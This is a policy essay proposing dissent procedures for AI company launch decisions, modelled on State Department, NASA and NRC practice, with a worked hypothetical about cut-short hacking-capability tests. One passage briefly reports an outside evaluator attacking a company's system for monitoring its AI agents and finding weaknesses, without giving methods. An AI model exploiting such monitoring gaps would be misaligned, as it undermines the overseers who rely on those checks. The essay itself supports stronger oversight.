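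The State Department's Dissent Channel carries criticism to senior officials, but they often leave the policy unchanged. In 2016, 51 officials used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about 1,000 signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, which the administration later rewrote because courts forced it to. Both messages leaked to the press. Although the department's rules forbid reprisals, the White House press secretary said that officials who disagreed with the ban should "either get with the program or they can go". In 1971, the department recalled Archer Blood, its consul general in Dhaka, after he and his staff protested against American silence about mass killings in East Pakistan.

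A message from the embassy in Kabul shows why the deadline matters. On 13 July 2021, 23 diplomats warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left. The government fell on 15 August. A reply at the early end of the normal range, 30 working days, would have come on 24 August, which was too late. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the message and responded to it, but the evacuation was still chaotic.

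Officials may also be franker with an outsider than with their superiors. *Stifling Dissent*, by the Project On Government Oversight, says that top diplomats and military officers told an independent government office of their profound doubts about the Afghan war. The public found out in December 2019, when the Washington Post published records of the interviews. An outside evaluator at an AI company might hear similar doubts if the company lets staff speak freely.

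### What transfers to an AI company

NASA is the closest model, because its managers have launch dates and budgets to defend. The NRC has no product to sell and no competitor to beat to market. An AI company could adopt NASA's separation by giving one senior person authority over required tests, with a budget and a bonus that don't depend on launch dates. If Ines's company had done this, the managers who moved the launch would have needed that person's agreement to stop the tests early, and Ines might never have had to object.

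David Robinson, who wanted OpenAI to work more like a nuclear plant, oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches in his three and a half years there. At that rate, a dissent procedure limited to major launches would cover only a few decisions a year, so a company could assign full-time reviewers to them. It would need full-time reviewers because a rival's announcement can bring a launch forward by weeks, leaving less time for review.

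Competition also makes the dispute harder to settle. If a competitor might release a similar model first, executives can say that a delay makes nobody safer. They may be right, but a cybersecurity expert reviewing Ines's objection can't judge that and should decide only whether nine days of tests were enough. Executives could then argue in writing for launching anyway, and the board could see that their case was commercial or strategic rather than technical.

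Some launches are easier to reverse than others. The shuttle crew in 2006 could have taken refuge if something had gone wrong. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, although criminals may already have used it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can't get them back. Objections to an irreversible release therefore deserve more time.

The NRC's way of ranking objections is harder to copy. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, while AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous their models are. A screener who thinks the danger is slight would give Ines's objection the lowest priority. The company could instead treat an objection as serious if the missing evidence could change which safeguards its safety framework requires.

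AI companies also have no equivalent of the bodies that oversee the NRC. NRC staff can go to an inspector general or to Congress, and Congress can ask for the files. In September 2026 two senior members of the appropriations committees, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, sent a letter demanding every non-concurrence and DPO about the NRC's sweeping revision of its rules, along with management's replies (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Executives have a reason to answer dissent well if they expect someone outside management to read the reply. At an AI company, that reader would have to be a board committee, an outside evaluator or, if the reply is published, the public.

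### Embedded evaluators and the White House commitments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) contains the most developed proposal for AI. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who usually works in a company's offices and has access to its internal systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. The evaluation group METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One person spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face.

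Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious findings move up in tiers:

- A senior employee responsible for safety reviews every finding and oversees the company's response.
- Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns go to a government body if the company's own governance has failed to deal with them.

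The company would also publish which recommendations it plans to adopt. This is better than most internal reporting policies, under which staff can't insist that a concern reach the board. But Charnock and colleagues designed these tiers for evaluators' findings rather than employees' objections. Ines could benefit only if she were free to talk to the evaluators, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information and work with outside groups. A company that wants evaluators to hear dissent should tell staff in writing what they may share.

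At OpenAI, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved in the attack and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. The third tier would also need a government body able to understand a technical finding and act on it before a launch.

The White House announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These voluntary commitments do not by themselves provide for dissent. Executives can overrule a safety team or dissolve it, as OpenAI did with its superalignment team. An auditor might check that a company has a reporting line without checking whether people who used it got a sensible answer.

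The coming standards could fill the gap by requiring a written answer by a fixed date, a reviewer from outside the team that made the decision, and a right of appeal to the board. A company could act sooner by putting a dissent procedure in its published safety framework. If the company is a large developer under California's law, that law would then require it to follow the procedure. Auditors could check the company's records to see whether it did.

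### Ten days before a launch

Suppose Ines's company plans to launch its model on Thursday 11 March 2027, and she objects on Monday 1 March, eight business days before the launch. The NRC's two trial cases averaged 7.5 business days, so even at that pace she would have half a day to appeal. The company would have to move faster or postpone the launch.

| March 2027 | What happens | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
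| Mon 1 | Ines files a two-page objection with the risk, the evidence she lacks and the alternative she wants | NRC |
| Tue 2 | She and the launch manager sign a page of agreed facts. A coordinator picks a reviewer from outside the product team, using a list Ines supplied | NASA for the agreed facts, NRC for the list |
| Wed 3 | The tests restart while the review continues | None found; only proposed |
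| Fri 5 | The reviewer reports to Ines and management | NRC, though usually with three reviewers and more time |
| Mon 8 | The executive above the launch manager gives a reasoned written answer | NRC |
| Tue 9 | Ines appeals to the board's safety committee | NRC staff can appeal to the top of their agency; at an AI company, only proposed |
| Wed 10 | The committee decides. Without a decision, the launch waits | NRC drafts normally wait for an answer; for AI launches, only proposed |
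| Tue 30 | The company publishes the file | NRC, for some cases; for AI, only proposed |

The reviewer looks at the model's results on 40 hacking tasks. It had solved 6 by the third day of testing, 11 by the sixth and 17 by the ninth, as the testers learned how to get better results from it. The total was still rising, so nine days of testing were too few to show what the model could do. If the total had stopped rising after the fifth day, the reviewer would have told Ines that she was wrong, and the launch could have gone ahead on time.

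The executive accepts the finding but wants to keep the launch date. He writes that the company will block requests for help with hacking and finish the tests after the launch. Ines appeals because nobody has checked whether the block would cover abilities that the testers haven't found yet. The committee agrees and postpones the launch until the tests are complete. A committee member who disagrees can have their dissent recorded in the minutes.

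Restarting the tests early saves eight days. The remaining twelve days of testing run from 3 to 14 March, the team studies the results on the 15th, and the model launches on the 16th, five days late. If the company had waited for the committee's decision before restarting the tests, they would have ended on 22 March and the model would have launched on the 24th. If Ines had lost, the company would have used some computing power and a few people's time on tests it had planned to run anyway.

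The company then has ten business days to prepare the file for publication, the target the NRC set in 2023 for deciding what to release. It publishes the objection, the agreed facts, the reviewer's conclusions, the executive's answer and the committee's decision. It leaves out the hacking techniques and names Ines only if she agrees. The NRC (2010) has released files like this, including one on a 2008 case that contains the memos about the panel and the appeal. A company would be tempted to publish only the cases in which it listened, so it should commit in advance to publishing all of them.

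Publication may also improve the procedure. According to Harrison, staff survey results at the Food and Drug Administration got better after the agency made differing opinions much more visible.

### Delay, misuse and false assurance

Executives will worry about delay, because five days matter in this industry and a company whose staff often object could lose customers to competitors. Few NRC decisions lead to a formal objection, which is somewhat reassuring, but the share would probably be higher for AI launches because they are more contentious. Fixed deadlines limit the delay, and a company can allow exceptions for emergencies, such as fixing a dangerous fault in a model already in use. In rare cases, the NRC lets managers sign a document before they finish answering an objection, but only after they consult the director of the office that runs the procedure.

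Some employees will misuse the procedure. One might file because she expects to lose her job, and another might object to every launch because he opposes the technology. The NRC sensibly refuses to reopen an issue without significant new information, and it still lets managers discipline someone for unrelated reasons. It also tells reviewers to ignore motives, since an employee with a grudge can be right about a test. Managers can misuse the procedure too, by telling anyone who raises a doubt in a meeting to fill in a form and then treating the absence of forms as agreement.

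False assurance is a more serious problem. A company could advertise its dissent procedure to regulators and customers while its executives rejected every objection with well-written explanations. Independent reviewers make this harder to hide, if the company publishes how often they agreed with the objector and how often the decision changed. If reviewers sided with staff eight times out of ten and executives changed nothing, the company would need to explain why. But the figures would not count people who were too frightened to file an objection, so the company would also need anonymous surveys like the NRC's.

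The company could also record who turned out to be right. Ines might predict in her objection that the model will solve at least 25 of the 40 tasks by the end of the full three weeks. If it solves 18, her managers have a reason to be more sceptical next time, but if it solves 30, they have a reason to stop cutting tests short.
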